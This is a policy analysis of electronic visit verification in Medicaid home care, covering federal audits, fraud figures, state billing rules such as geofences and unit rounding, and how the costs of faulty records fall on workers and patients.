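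HHS OIG asked for a refund of $8.1 million because of missing background checks, excess hours, wrong rates and missing plans, which affected 39 lines. It did not seek repayment for manual entries or missing EVV data. Including the state's share, the estimated overpayment was at least $15.7 million, or about 5% of the spending that the sample represented. EVV could help with some of these errors. Location records, for example, helped the auditors spot agencies that had charged the Denver rate for care outside Denver. But EVV could not have prevented the most common error, missing background checks, because visit records do not show whether anyone checked a worker's criminal record.

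Some cases remain ambiguous even with the records. One agency billed for an average of 121 hours of care a day over eight days, while its timesheets supported about five. The agency said delays in renewing patients' eligibility had led it to bill months of earlier care under dates in March. In another case, the EVV records placed a worker's phone at the patient's home on five consecutive days, but a different worker had signed the timesheets. The agency said the first worker had car trouble and a colleague filled in. If so, the patient received her care, but the verified record listed the wrong person.

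Colorado blamed a software defect for missing locations and unresolved location flags, and said it had corrected the state's own system in July 2025. HHS OIG accepted that the cause was technical but kept its findings. Colorado also believed that GPS coordinates alone met the law's location requirement, even when they showed that the worker was away from the patient's home. HHS OIG wanted agencies to review such records and enter the alternative location. CMS's guidance seems to support Colorado's reading, since it calls for only the places where the service starts and stops. An agency that wants to avoid trouble will still follow the auditors' stricter reading.

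The largest sum at stake in Colorado involved self-direction. Timesheets for all 50 self-directed lines in the sample gave dates and times but not tasks. HHS OIG therefore set aside an estimated $45.7 million in federal money for CMS to rule on. With the state's share, this comes to $89 million, or 30% of the spending under audit. Colorado argues that its agreement with CMS allows this flexibility and that a separate worksheet lists the permitted tasks. HHS OIG answers that the timesheets don't show whether workers followed each patient's plan. If HHS OIG wins, Denise would have to record bathing and dressing separately, even though Ruth employs her and is satisfied with her work. All six Colorado recommendations were still open in early December 2026.

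Kansas had done better on verification in HHS OIG's *Kansas's Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved* (2024). Auditors found verification problems in 9 of 105 sampled lines and estimated that 9% of all lines had them. But 30 of the 105, and an estimated 28% of all lines, were at least partly unallowable for other reasons. In 20 of those 30, the worker had done a task outside the patient's care plan, in one case preparing a meal for someone whose plan did not include help with meals. A payer has reason to object, because it approved money for particular needs, but an improper payment like this one can still benefit the patient.

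The 9% for Kansas also depends on what the auditors counted. Every line in the sample was flagged for not matching a scheduled visit, because the state did not require agencies to use the scheduling function. HHS OIG left this flag out of its total, but warned that agencies were approving bills in bulk and might be missing the flags that mattered. Kansas agreed to all four recommendations, and according to its records, HHS OIG closed them as implemented in March 2026. Kansas did not have to repay anything. According to Colorado, the auditors said this was because errors are hard to tie to particular payments under managed care. HHS OIG said only that each audit stands on its own.

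An audit of a single agency in Bellaire, Texas, found many incomplete records but little possible overbilling. State auditors reviewed 14,912 corrections to visit records and found that 12,136 lacked required information or documents, Home Health Line reports. The possible overbilling came to just over $15,000.

### Has verification reduced fraud?

Each state has a Medicaid Fraud Control Unit, which investigates fraud and prosecutes it or refers it to prosecutors. In fiscal 2024, these units obtained 298 fraud convictions involving personal care workers, or 36% of all their fraud convictions. No other type of provider had more. From 2015 to 2022, the average was well over 400 a year, or 43%. KFF, which reports these figures, notes that the earlier years came before electronic visit verification (EVV) was fully in place.

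This is some evidence in favour of EVV. The number of people using Medicaid home care was growing, so convictions per patient fell even faster than the totals. The falling share is more informative than the falling count, because convictions of every kind would probably have dropped together if the units had simply lost staff. Instead, convictions involving personal care fell faster than the rest. The 2024 figures imply about 530 fraud convictions involving other providers. If the earlier average was exactly 400 personal care convictions, at 43% of all fraud convictions, it implies the same number for other providers, and a higher average implies somewhat more.

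Several other explanations also fit these figures. The units may have moved their investigators to larger cases against other kinds of provider. Convictions can come years after the crime, so some 2024 convictions probably concern visits made before the state had EVV. The earlier period is also an imperfect baseline, because most states had to have EVV for personal care by January 2021 and Kansas had used it for some services since 2012.

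Using convictions to judge EVV has a deeper problem, because they count only the fraud that somebody detected and proved. EVV might reduce convictions by deterring fraud, or increase them by giving prosecutors better evidence. Dishonest workers might also learn to get around the software, for example by leaving a phone at the patient's home. HHS OIG argued in Colorado that EVV is a preventive control, so a lack of proven fraud does not show that the risk is gone. That argument is fair, but supporters could then treat either a rise or a fall in convictions as a success.

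A better test would compare states that adopted EVV at different dates, measuring missed visits and hours of care received as well as money. Neither KFF's comparison nor the audits do this. HHS OIG's *Use of Electronic Visit Verification Data for Medicaid Personal Care Services* (2024) announced a national evaluation, but its aim is to find out how complete the data are and how states use them to protect programme funds. HHS OIG expected to publish the evaluation in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, but in late July the project page still listed only the announcement. Four more state audits are under way, and the series should finish in fiscal 2028.

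KFF's *What to Know About Recent Federal Actions Involving State Medicaid Program Integrity* (2026) concludes that there are no reliable measures of fraud in Medicaid as a whole. Investigators can confirm fraud only after they find it.

### Location tracking and the burden of verification

A draft successor law, Cures 2.0, would have banned location tracking and biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans, from EVV systems. States would still have had to verify visits and meet the same deadlines. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, joined other state associations in asking Congress to drop the ban. NAMD's *State Associations Request Removal of EVV GPS Ban* argues that the ban would create major compliance problems and costs for states that had already built their systems.

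This argument is about money already spent, and it would apply to almost any change in the rules. The case for the ban is about privacy. A worker's phone records the worker's location, and if Denise takes Ruth to a clinic or to church, it also records Ruth's. Since CMS accepts check-ins by telephone, a state could comply with both the ban and section 12006.

The Colorado audit contains a better argument for GPS. The state lets workers check in by mobile phone as well as by landline, and its system links each approved number to the patient's home address. HHS OIG pointed out that a worker could call from her own home on an approved phone and the system would still record the patient's address. In 55 of the 160 lines, the software had added an address to the state's data that the original visit record lacked. Without GPS, then, the recorded location may be little more than an assumption. A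 landline would be more reliable, but not every patient has one. Congress had evidently not imposed the ban by July 2026, when HHS OIG recommended that Colorado make agencies correct their GPS exceptions.

Agencies complain mainly about administrative work. *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification* (Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association, 2026), a presentation by Damon Terzaghi of the trade group National Alliance for Care at Home, sets out the Alliance's requests. The Alliance wants an exemption for home health care and national standards so that different systems can exchange data. Ten years after the law passed, it also wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine whether states' systems were "minimally burdensome" to agencies and whether the policy saved money.

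The projected saving of $290 million over ten years is $29 million a year. Spread over everyone who uses Medicaid home care, that is roughly $12 a year per patient on MACPAC's count and $6 on KFF's. The true figure for patients whose visits need verification should be higher, because not everyone gets such visits and states may save money as well. Even so, a few extra hours of work per patient each year could cancel the saving. This rough calculation leaves out what patients gain when EVV reveals a missed visit, and the harms that workers and patients described in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers* (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021). The review that the Alliance wants would measure only the burden on agencies.

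### Federal pressure in 2026

In 2026 the federal government began to put far more money at risk than section 12006 does. CMS used its power to *withhold* future payments from a state it finds out of compliance, after offering a hearing, and its power to *defer* payment for past care until the state shows that the spending was allowable.

In January, CMS threatened to withhold funds from Minnesota. It lifted the threat in March when it accepted the state's plan to correct its failings, on the condition that the state carries the plan out. Separately, CMS had deferred $350 million in funds for the state by June. A federal court refused to block the first of these deferrals, though it called that deferral "historically unprecedented in its size and timing". The two sides then paused the lawsuit to negotiate.

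In May, CMS deferred $1.3 billion for California, of which $1.1 billion was for home care. It had asked the state for data within two weeks and refused an extension, and the state took five weeks to finish supplying the data. According to KFF, CMS attributed $501 million of the home care amount to the growth of California's spending compared with other states, and $632 million to delayed claims and "statistical outliers". CMS did not explain in its letter how it had identified the outliers.

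Growth in spending is weak evidence of fraud, because spending also rises when a state moves people out of nursing homes or raises workers' pay. California and Maine both replied to federal inquiries that CMS had approved and often encouraged such policies. CMS has also publicly confirmed errors in its analysis of New York's data. California can still recover the deferred money by justifying its claims, but in the meantime it has to find $1.3 billion. The state is in much the same position as an agency whose bill has been flagged under a rule it cannot inspect.

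CMS has also put pressure on every other state. In April it asked them all to recheck high-risk providers quickly, and warned that it would consider any state's failure to do so when judging how likely fraud was there. In December it urged states to hold managed care plans more accountable, according to HomeCare's *CMS Urges States to Crack Down on Managed Care Plans* (2026).

Measures against fraud have also hurt people whom nobody accused of it. When Minnesota began reviewing bills for 14 services before payment, it held even correct ones for as long as federal rules allow, according to Terzaghi's presentation. It also closed its Housing Stabilization Services programme because of fraud. That stopped the fraudulent bills but also ended the service for everyone who needed it.

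States sometimes disagree with the federal payer. Colorado refused HHS OIG's recommendation to limit manual entries, arguing that rigid caps or automatic denials could disrupt patients' access to care. CMS, however, has encouraged states to adopt automatic claim denial, which means refusing any bill without a matching visit record. Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association lists Missouri, Ohio, North Carolina and Texas among the states that have adopted it.

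One of CMS's own performance measures rewards this choice. It is the share of *paid* claims that have a complete, matching visit record. Suppose a state receives 1,000 claims and 900 have a match. If it pays them all, it scores 90%. If it denies the 100 without a match, it scores 100%, because denied claims drop out of the calculation. It would score 100% even if 80 of the denied claims were for visits that took place but weren't recorded because the worker's phone had failed.

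## How verification rules decide what counts as a visit

When a payer refuses every bill without a matching visit record, the software's criteria for a visit determine which bills get paid. States set these criteria in technical rules for software vendors. The Arkansas Department of Human Services has published a short set of rules that applies when an agency buys its own software instead of using AuthentiCare, the state's free system.

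The document is undated, but its rules appear to still be in force. Arkansas Department of Human Services' *EVV Personal Care Services*, the state's current page for agencies, requires outside software to match them. The agency and its vendor must both sign a statement that they have applied the settings. If the vendor cannot comply, the agency must find another vendor or switch to AuthentiCare, the state's system. Even agencies with outside software bill through AuthentiCare, because their software sends visits there for claims processing.

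### The Arkansas settings

A few of the rules mainly help workers and patients. The software must run in English and Spanish, and workers must be able to check in from a landline as well as a mobile app.

The geofence, the area within which a worker can clock in without a flag, "must be set at 1/8 of a mile", or 660 feet. If that is a radius, the geofence around Ruth's home covers about 31 acres, so a worker could clock in from a neighbour's house or a parked car nearby without a flag.

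The time limit is seven minutes for visits that start early or late and 30 minutes for visits that do not happen. These limits apply only if the agency uses the software for scheduling, which the state left optional after hearing from agencies. Skipping the scheduler suits a coordinator who moves visits at short notice, because the software then has no timetable to compare them with. But it is worse for patients, because the agency also avoids the 30-minute limit, the only setting on the list that could warn somebody that Ruth is still in bed and no worker has come.

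Arkansas pays in units of 15 minutes and rounds to the nearest one. If *m* is the length of a visit in whole minutes, the state's table follows the formula

units = ⌊(*m* + 7) ÷ 15⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A visit of 37 minutes earns two units, because 44 ÷ 15 is just under three. A visit of 38 minutes earns three. One extra minute is therefore worth a quarter of an hour's payment.

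Over many visits of varied length, the rounding errors should roughly cancel. Among any 15 consecutive visit lengths in whole minutes, seven overpay the agency by one to seven minutes, seven underpay it by the same amounts, and one is exact. The errors don't cancel for very short visits, because a visit of seven minutes or less earns nothing. Three seven-minute visits to help Ruth to the toilet would earn no units, while a single 21-minute visit would earn one.

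Payers could round differently. For services to people with developmental disabilities, the Ohio Department of Medicaid (2025) tells agencies to add up the day's minutes before converting them into units. Under Arkansas's rounding, two 37-minute visits would count as four units if the agency converted each visit separately, but five if it added the minutes first. Two 38-minute visits would count as six units if converted separately, but five if added first.

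The last part of the Arkansas rules lists 13 exceptions, 11 at the "critical" level and two at the "informational" level. The examples in the right-hand column of this table are invented.

| Exception | Level | How a real visit could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Check-in or check-out outside the fence | Critical | The worker meets the patient at a clinic |
| Check-in or check-out from an unauthorised phone | Critical | The worker borrows the clinic's telephone |
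| More units than the authorisation has left | Critical | The visit runs over |
| Patient or worker not eligible | Critical | Somebody renewed the paperwork late |
| Duplicate visit | Critical | The worker records the visit twice after the app fails |
| Overlapping services, claims or patients | Critical | The worker cooks one meal for a married couple |
| No activity code | Informational | The worker forgets to enter the code |
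| No patient attestation | Informational | The patient is asleep when the worker leaves |

The two informational exceptions concern what the worker did and whether the patient confirms the visit, the entries most directly about the care. A bill can go through without either. There is a reasonable case for making confirmation optional. Ruth has dementia, and if her confirmation were required, the agency's income would depend on whether she was awake and willing to sign when Denise left. Workers might also press patients to sign. But a missing confirmation is still only informational if Ruth refuses because nobody came, so she has no way under these rules to stop a false bill.

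### A visit to the clinic and a visit that never happened

In a December 2023 notice, the Arkansas Department of Human Services told agencies that claims with critical exceptions "will not be processed until the exception has been cleared". Informational exceptions did not delay payment. The state now keeps the notice for reference only, so the procedure may have changed.

Suppose Ruth lives in Arkansas and has an appointment at a clinic half a mile from home. Her daughter drops her off. Denise meets her there, checks in on the app at 9:00, helps her undress for the examination, brings her home and checks out at 9:38. The 38-minute visit counts as three units. The check-out is within the permitted distance of Ruth's home, but the check-in is four times that distance away, so the software raises a critical exception, which the agency has to clear before the bill can proceed.

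Using a telephone at the clinic would not have helped Denise, because the state has not authorised that number for Ruth. If Ruth had only two units left on her authorisation, a visit of 38 minutes rather than 37 would have exceeded her hours and added a second critical exception.

Now suppose a dishonest worker parks 600 feet from Ruth's house, checks in on the app, sits in the car for 38 minutes and checks out. The location is inside the fence. The worker enters no activity code and Ruth confirms nothing, which produces two informational exceptions. If Ruth has three units left and the other details are in order, the bill can proceed. The rules therefore allow payment for a visit in which Ruth received no care, even though they hold up payment for the visit in which she did.

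### From the record to the bill

States tie payment to the visit record in different ways. Arkansas requires agencies to send their bills through the verification system. From November 2022, the state suspended for a week any bill that an agency sent straight to the payment system, and from December it denied such bills, according to *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*, a presentation by a state Medicaid official (Bibb, 2023).

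Other states compare a bill with a separate database of visits. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *EVV Claims Validation* announced automatic denial of claims that fail this check, starting with care given on 1 April 2026. The rule covers services including personal care, respite and housekeeping, and also applies to self-directed care.

*EVV Claims Validation* (Jameson, 2026), a memo from Missouri's health department, told agencies with denied bills to look up the error, correct the mismatch and send the bill again. The first payment under the new rule was due on 24 April. An agency that corrected a rejected bill by that date could expect its money on 7 May, 13 days late. The memo went out less than two weeks after the rule took effect and already mentioned a high volume of inquiries. Jameson warned that the state would not prioritize general requests for help.

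Ohio began denying unmatched bills in two of its main home care waivers on 1 January 2026. The Ohio Department of Medicaid (2026) extended the rule in March to private duty nursing and to waiver care under a managed care programme. Agencies in Ohio have up to 350 days after a service to submit a claim, so they have plenty of time to correct visit records if they can afford to wait for payment. But since April, when an agency using outside software edits a visit by hand, the record must carry reason code 99, and the state's system rejects the visit if it carries any other.

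Payment can depend even on the order in which bills arrive. In November 2023 Arkansas began denying bills for attendant care, a waiver service, until it had paid for 256 units (64 hours) of personal care in the same month. The software check enforced an older, sensible policy of using up the standard benefit before the waiver, but it went by the order of payment rather than the order of care. An agency could therefore be denied payment for care its worker had provided in the right order, so the state advised agencies to send the two kinds of bill on separate days. By December the state was notifying agencies that it had deactivated the check.

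### Limits on manual corrections

Automatic denial gives agencies a strong reason to correct records by hand. If Denise's phone fails, someone in the office can type in her times so that the bill matches. But the office could also enter a visit that never took place, and both entries would look the same in the software. Several states therefore now limit how often agencies may correct records by hand.

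*New Jersey Strengthens Oversight of Medicaid Home Care Services* (New Jersey Department of Human Services, 2026) says the state has found agencies editing a high volume of visits by hand. From January 2027, agencies that serve patients in managed care will have to verify at least 80% of visits electronically. An agency that manually corrected 21 of its 100 visits would reach 79% and miss the target.

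That result depends on the exclusions, because the state will leave visits affected by certain circumstances out of the calculation. If one of the 21 corrections qualified, the agency would have 79 electronic visits out of 99, or 79.8%, and would still fail. If two qualified, it would have 79 out of 98, or 80.6%, and would pass. Whether a network failure counts as an exclusion, for example, could therefore matter more to this agency than a small change in the target.

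The target measures how an agency records its visits, which is only loosely related to whether they took place. An agency that made 80 real visits and typed in 20 false ones would meet the target, while one that honestly corrected 21 of 100 visit records would miss it. A high rate of manual entry may still be a useful reason to look more closely, because an agency that invents visits has to enter them somehow, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular visit.

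Since April 2026, Michigan has expected agencies to have no manual edits in 85% of their verified visits each quarter, according to the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) Compliance* (2026). A visit fails this test, whatever the reason, if somebody adds or changes a clock time, if the worker's name is missing, or if the app recorded no GPS position. Suppose a worker forgets to clock out and the record shows six hours instead of two. Correcting the record lowers the bill, but it counts against the agency just as adding four hours would. An agency close to the 85% threshold therefore has some reason to leave small errors uncorrected.

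Michigan also calculates the figure separately for each payer. An agency might have 90 visits for one plan, nine of them edited, and ten visits for another, two of them edited. Its overall rate is 89%, which is above the target, but it fails for the second plan because two forgotten clock-ins in ten visits are enough to lower that rate to 80%.

The state or the plan may first order retraining, ask for a compliance plan or call the agency to a meeting, and may take stronger action if the problem persists. New agencies get a grace period, which lasts until the end of June for an agency that enrols in February.

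Highmark Wholecare's *2026 EVV Compliance Enforcement for Home Health Providers* (2025) reports the same 85% target in Pennsylvania. In Massachusetts, however, home health agencies had to reach 30% by December 2025, with a second target of 40%, according to Home Care Alliance of Massachusetts' *MassHealth Details Major Operational Shifts Set to Impact Home Health Providers* (2025). According to Delaware DMMA's *DMMA EVV Provider Forum* (2025), the state would consider a cap only after the system was working adequately and bills were matching visits. These figures are not strictly comparable because the states do not all measure the same thing, but they probably reflect what each state thinks its agencies can manage more than any estimate of fraud. Michigan gave no reason in its bulletin for choosing 85%. Colorado estimates that 19 to 25% of visits are entered manually, a range that includes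 New Jersey's threshold.

### Why a matching record is a weak proxy

The payer wants to pay for care that a worker actually gave, and its proxy for that is a bill that matches a visit record. This proxy can reject real care, as with the clinic visit, or accept a visit without care, as with the parked car. Changing the size of the fence reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Arkansas could extend its fence to half a mile to include the clinic, but the fence would then cover 16 times the area, and a worker could clock in from any street within it without going near Ruth.

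Another weakness of matching claims to visit records is that the agency supplies both. Its worker creates the visit record, its office can edit that record, and its billing staff write the claim. A match therefore shows only that the agency's paperwork is consistent. This is still useful, because careless agencies and lazy fraudsters often produce inconsistent paperwork. GPS data from a phone do not prove that care was given, but they are harder to invent than a typed time, which is the best argument for limiting manual edits.

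Sometimes an agency has to adjust the bill to fit the record. Ohio gives the example of a worker who provides two services in one day, with the verification system showing eight units in total. If the agency rounds each service separately, it gets four units and five, which is one too many. Ohio lets the agency decide which service loses a unit. The billed total then matches the record, but the split between the two services is partly an accounting choice.

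A rising match rate is hard to interpret. Workers could be missing fewer visits, getting used to the app, or avoiding taking patients out, or the office could be making corrections faster. Only fewer missed visits would clearly be an improvement in care, and a payer that looks only at the match rate cannot tell which explanation is right.

A better specification could remove some of the errors. The state could let agencies register a clinic as a second address for Ruth, or accept a check-in from outside the geofence when the clinic confirms the appointment. Neither change would catch a worker who sits in the car outside the house. The payer would need evidence from inside the home to catch that, and the patient is the obvious source.

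### What California does differently

California's In-Home Supportive Services programme, in which patients hire their own workers, depends much more on the patient. According to the California Department of Social Services' guidance for workers, *In-Home Supportive Services (IHSS) Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) Location Services* (2023), a worker who does not live with the patient checks in and out once a day and selects either "home" or "community". The system records the worker's location only if they select "home".

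| Setting | Arkansas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Must match the patient's home at both ends of the visit | Captured only when the worker selects "home" |
| Meeting the patient at a clinic | Critical exception | Worker selects "community" |
| Basis for payment | Units calculated from the visit's minutes | Hours and minutes that the worker reports |
| Patient's confirmation | A missing one is informational | Patient approves or rejects the timesheet |
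| One worker with two patients at once | Critical exception | Check-in times may overlap |

Under California's rules, Denise would choose "community" at the clinic and "home" when she checked out, and the trip would raise no exception. She could correct mistakes without penalty until she submitted her timesheet, as Disability Rights California's *DRC Position on Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)* (2023) confirms. The state still bases pay on the hours workers report, not on the time between check-in and check-out, according to the California Department of Social Services' current page, *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) for Recipients and Providers*.

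California restricts where patients can receive care. Accompanying Ruth to a doctor, shopping, running errands and sometimes doing laundry count as community services, but bathing and dressing must take place in her own home. If Denise bathed Ruth at her daughter's house and selected "community", the software might accept the entry even though the programme forbids the visit. Repeatedly selecting "community" may also prompt the county to look into the case.

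California had to adopt some of these settings under federal law. After patients and workers objected to GPS, the state had asked workers to enter their own location. CMS decided that this did not satisfy the federal verification law, and California paid penalties from January 2021 while its system did not comply. The state therefore had to capture location electronically at the start and end of the day. But each state decides how large a geofence is, how to round minutes, what level to assign each exception and how much weight to give the patient's approval, since California and Arkansas settle these differently under the same federal law.

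The main objection to California's approach is that patients can approve hours that nobody worked. *California's Response to CMS' Request for Program Integrity Action Plan* (California Department of Health Care Services, 2026) says that patients sign timesheets under penalty of perjury. This deters a patient who understands what she is signing, but it is a weaker safeguard for Ruth, who may forget a missed visit, or for a patient whose worker is a relative.

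The state referred 15 cases from the programme to prosecutors as credible allegations of fraud in the 2024–25 fiscal year, when nearly 800,000 people were using it. That number is tiny, but it includes only cases that investigators found and thought worth referring. Looser location checks could make some fraud harder to find, so the figure cannot show that the patient's signature works as well as a geofence.

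California does not require workers who live with the patient to check in, but in 2026 Ohio Medicaid proposed ending its exemption for these workers and making GPS compulsory for every user of its verification system. Under Ohio's proposal, a daughter who lives with her mother would have to log the visit in their shared home before the state would pay her for helping her mother out of bed.

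## Who bears the cost when the record is wrong

When verification software rejects a visit that took place, the worker has already done the work and the patient has already received the care, so someone has to bear the cost. Suppose Denise spends two hours with Ruth. The agency bills $50 for the visit and owes Denise $30 in wages. Denise's phone failed, so the bill has no matching record and the payer refuses it. The table compares each party's outcome with what it would have been if the record had been correct. In this example, the figures are invented and the record is never corrected.

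| What happens next | Payer | Agency | Denise | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency pays Denise anyway | +$50 | −$50 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency does not pay Denise | +$50 | −$20 | −$30 | 0 |
| Ruth pays Denise herself | +$50 | −$20 | 0 | −$30 |

The payer is $50 ahead in every row, because it has paid nothing for the care it authorised and Ruth received. It therefore has little financial reason to handle correction requests quickly.

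The party that *bears the cost* is the one left short of money, time or care after everyone else has passed on what losses they can. Designers may want to protect Ruth from missed visits and still build a system whose mistakes harm Denise. Economists make a similar distinction about taxes, where the party that sends the money to the government is often not the one that ends up poorer. Who ends up with the losses is evidence of whose interests the whole arrangement protects, including the software and the contracts and payment policies around it.

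A good reason to make the agency pay for missing records is that it will then train its workers and replace broken phones. That doesn't justify charging Denise for a fault in the state's server, because she can't prevent it.

### Late pay and patients' savings

Miller and colleagues at the University of California San Francisco interviewed 12 patients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas, which had all started or piloted verification by late 2017. The telephone interviews lasted about an hour each. Their summary groups the answers under seven themes: lower quality and quantity of care, technical and operational problems, privacy, workers' pay, recruitment and retention, perceived benefits, and users' recommendations.

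All 20 people had run into technical or operational problems. Calls to the clock-in line dropped or got a busy signal. Sometimes the system read back the wrong time for a call or placed the worker at the house next door. One patient said a location error could delay a worker's pay by one to three weeks. The median wage for this work in Ohio was then $11.41 an hour, so a worker doing 30 hours a week would have been owed about $1,000 after three weeks. Even if the money eventually arrives, the worker has in effect lent it to her employer or the state without interest.

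Correcting a mistake also took unpaid time. Workers in self-directed care usually had to correct records themselves on a website that several people found laborious, while agency workers had to keep asking whether office staff had made the change. Some interviewees complained that they could not look up past clock-ins, which made it hard to prove that a payment was short. One worker thought this was deliberate. She did not believe a claim she had heard that the payroll system was too old to print hours on a payslip.

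When a home care worker in Arkansas went unpaid, her patient lost money too. The Arkansas Department of Human Services introduced verification for self-directed care in April 2021. In *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects*, McCarty Carino (2021) interviewed the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who had written about the results for the *Guardian*. One patient, LeDanté Walker, bought his worker a second phone so that she could use the app. Her first pay then failed to arrive, leaving her $900 short for two weeks' work, and Walker spent all his emergency savings to support her. This case matches the last row of the table, except that no agency was involved. An agency might have advanced the wages, but in self-directed care the patient may be the only person with both a reason and some money to do so.

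Arkansas and its contractor, Palco, replied that the launch had been harder than expected, but that they had solved the problems and workers were being paid. Eubanks disagreed. In late July she was still hearing of workers who had gone unpaid since March, and Legal Aid of Arkansas was still taking many calls. Both accounts could be partly true if most workers were being paid again but a backlog remained. The state now directs these workers to Time4Care, an app from a different company, so Walker's case is evidence of a bad launch but weak evidence about the current software.

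Patients can also lose their workers when pay is late. Patients told Miller and colleagues that several workers had quit because the system was too much trouble for the wage. Another worker, who was legally blind and deaf in one ear, could not use the system effectively and lost her job for failing to report her hours correctly. Her patient said officials never tried to find an alternative for her.

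### Staying at home to avoid a flag

Patients also lose care time. Several told Miller and colleagues that they sometimes needed the toilet when the worker arrived but had to wait while she clocked in. One said that clocking in took three to four minutes and clocking out took the same. Over seven visits a week, Ruth would lose 42 to 56 minutes of her 14 hours of care, or 5 to 7%, and the payer would still count that time as care.

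People also rearrange their days to keep the visit record correct. *Views of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) among home-based personal assistance services consumers* (Gallopyn and Iezzoni, 2020) draws on interviews with 21 patients and 20 workers about home care in general. Verification was not on the list of questions, but 13 patients and ten workers talked about it. One patient used to meet a worker downtown for about 20 minutes to have a leg bag emptied and get something quick to eat, and thought it absurd to clock in and out for that. Another asked a worker to pick up groceries on her way over, but the worker refused because she had to clock in at the house first. Her record would have been accurate, but the patient lost a convenience that would have cost the payer nothing.

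Alexandra Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification* (2021) draws on interviews with 20 workers and patients across the United States, as well as advocates and activists. She concluded that the monitoring had a chilling effect on patients' daily lives. Miriam Shestack, a law student, retells one of her cases on the labour blog OnLabor. Rafaela is the registered worker for her mother, Ana, and also has two young children. On busy days she brings Ana to her own house, and the app flags the visit. Mateescu attributes much of the burden to state policies and technology that were more invasive than federal law required, which fits the differences between Arkansas and California.

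A flag can change behaviour even if it never stops a payment. In Arkansas, a worker named Melissa took her patient Kevin to a doctor's appointment that ran late, and she clocked out where they stopped for a meal on the way home. The next morning her agency rang to ask why she had clocked out at Pizza Hut, although Kevin's care plan covered meals, transport and medical appointments. The state told Eubanks that such geofence messages were only informational, but a couple of calls like this could persuade people to eat at home.

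How often this happens is uncertain. In a 2020 survey by the National Council on Independent Living, a third of people using electronic visit verification said they stayed home more often for fear of a flag and lost wages. The council is a disability rights organisation that had opposed the technology, and the pandemic gave disabled people other strong reasons to stay home that year. The survey is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how common it is.

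Some of the privacy harms were severe. One of Miller and colleagues' interviewees had survived a sexual assault, and her attacker was still stalking her. She had used a post office box to hide where she lived, but the verification system required a real address. Another patient lost a worker who lived in a women's shelter and would not keep a location app on her phone. Patients who entered hours by computer had to give their own Social Security numbers to their workers, and one of these patients had already had her identity stolen by a former worker.

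Other fears may have been about tracking that did not happen. Several people in all three states did not know whether the system was tracking them by GPS. *The Vast Surveillance Network That Traps Thousands of Disabled Medicaid Recipients* (Aboulafia and Claypool, 2023) describes one person in Ohio who kept the verification device in the refrigerator between visits for privacy. A clear explanation of what the device recorded might have eased some of this worry, but it would not have helped the woman who needed to hide her address.

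Mateescu (2024), in *Working against the Clock*, adds that verification separates paid from unpaid care more finely. Rafaela's day with her mother used to be one continuous stretch, and Medicaid paid for part of it. Once she has to clock in and out, each minute is either paid or unpaid. Researchers in England have studied what happens to the unpaid minutes.

### How an extra hour goes unpaid

Moore and Hayes (2018), in *The Electronic Monitoring of Care Work*, studied two neighbouring local authorities in south-west England in 2014 and 2015. They interviewed 14 workers, six council officers, managers or owners of three agencies, and two representatives of a software supplier. Workers clocked in and out by calling a free number from the patient's telephone. Both councils had previously paid agencies for the visits they ordered, but the new records let them pay only for *contact time*, the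 time a worker spent in the patient's home.

A worker described what happened when a patient fell or became ill and she stayed for an extra hour: "The council won't pay them, so the agency won't pay us." *Taking worker productivity to a new level* (Moore and Hayes, 2017) quotes rates from an agency manager in one of the authorities, where the council paid agencies at most £14.20 an hour and the lowest wage was £7.45. Suppose a patient falls during a half-hour visit and the worker stays for 90 minutes until an ambulance comes. The loss then passes down in four steps.

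1. The council pays £7.10 for the half hour it ordered.
2. The agency would owe about £11.18 in wages for the full 90 minutes. It would lose about £4 on the visit before paying for its office, coordinators or software.
3. The agency pays the worker for half an hour, or about £3.73. Her real wage is about £2.48 an hour.
4. The worker can avoid the loss only by leaving on time, with the patient still on the floor.

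The worker bears the loss because she is the one with the patient, while the council and the agency can each refuse to pay without seeing the patient. Another worker, who had called an ambulance after a fall, said that nobody could simply walk away. When a worker stays, her next patient has to wait.

The council's rules were less strict than the worker's account suggests. The council investigated visits that ran more than 10% over, and refused to pay only if it thought the extra time unjustified. A fall would seem to justify it. The worker was repeating what her agency had told its staff, and the agency may never have asked the council for the money. The agency had little to gain from arguing with the council over £14.20 for the extra hour, and it could avoid the argument by not paying her.

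Emergencies account for only some of the unpaid time. One worker described making six visits between seven in the morning and two in the afternoon and being paid for three and a quarter hours. Agencies scheduled little or no travel time between visits, so workers arrived late, left on time and lost pay for the missing minutes. One of the councils paid nothing for visits that workers had not logged correctly. Workers could not always log a visit by telephone, because some patients feared the charge and would not let them make the call, and sometimes the line was busy.

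Pay also depended on how visit times were rounded. The agency manager said that under the older system, a worker who stayed 22 minutes was paid for a quarter of an hour and one who stayed 23 minutes was paid for half an hour. At £7.45 an hour, the extra minute was worth £1.86. One council was moving to payment by the minute, which would raise the pay for 22 minutes to £2.73 and cut the pay for 23 minutes to £2.86. Workers knew where the cut-off was and could stay until they reached it, so as a group they would probably lose pay under the new system.

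The council gained when visits ran short. One of the two councils reported saving 10% of its budget for buying adult social care after it began paying only for care delivered. Part of this saving was reasonable, since the council no longer paid when a patient sent the worker away because her daughter was there. Other visits were short because the worker was late or had to rush. The supplier's marketing manager said that half-hour visits often became 18 or 20 minutes by the end of the day. When the council pays by contact time, it doesn't pay for the missing minutes, but the patient still goes without that care.

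Monitoring does not always have these effects. *Care in a Time of Austerity* (Hayes and Moore, 2016) discusses an earlier survey of council employees whose pay and hours did not depend on the electronic record. Monitoring made their work more intense but did not make them less willing to do more than the job required. Moore and Hayes also studied seven councils that had adopted the Ethical Care Charter of the public service union UNISON, which calls for better pay and paid travel time. Only one of these councils paid agencies by the minute, and one of its agencies covered the difference itself, partly because replacing workers who quit would also cost money. With similar software, the loss can therefore fall on the council, the agency or the worker, depending on the contracts and on who is in a position to refuse it.

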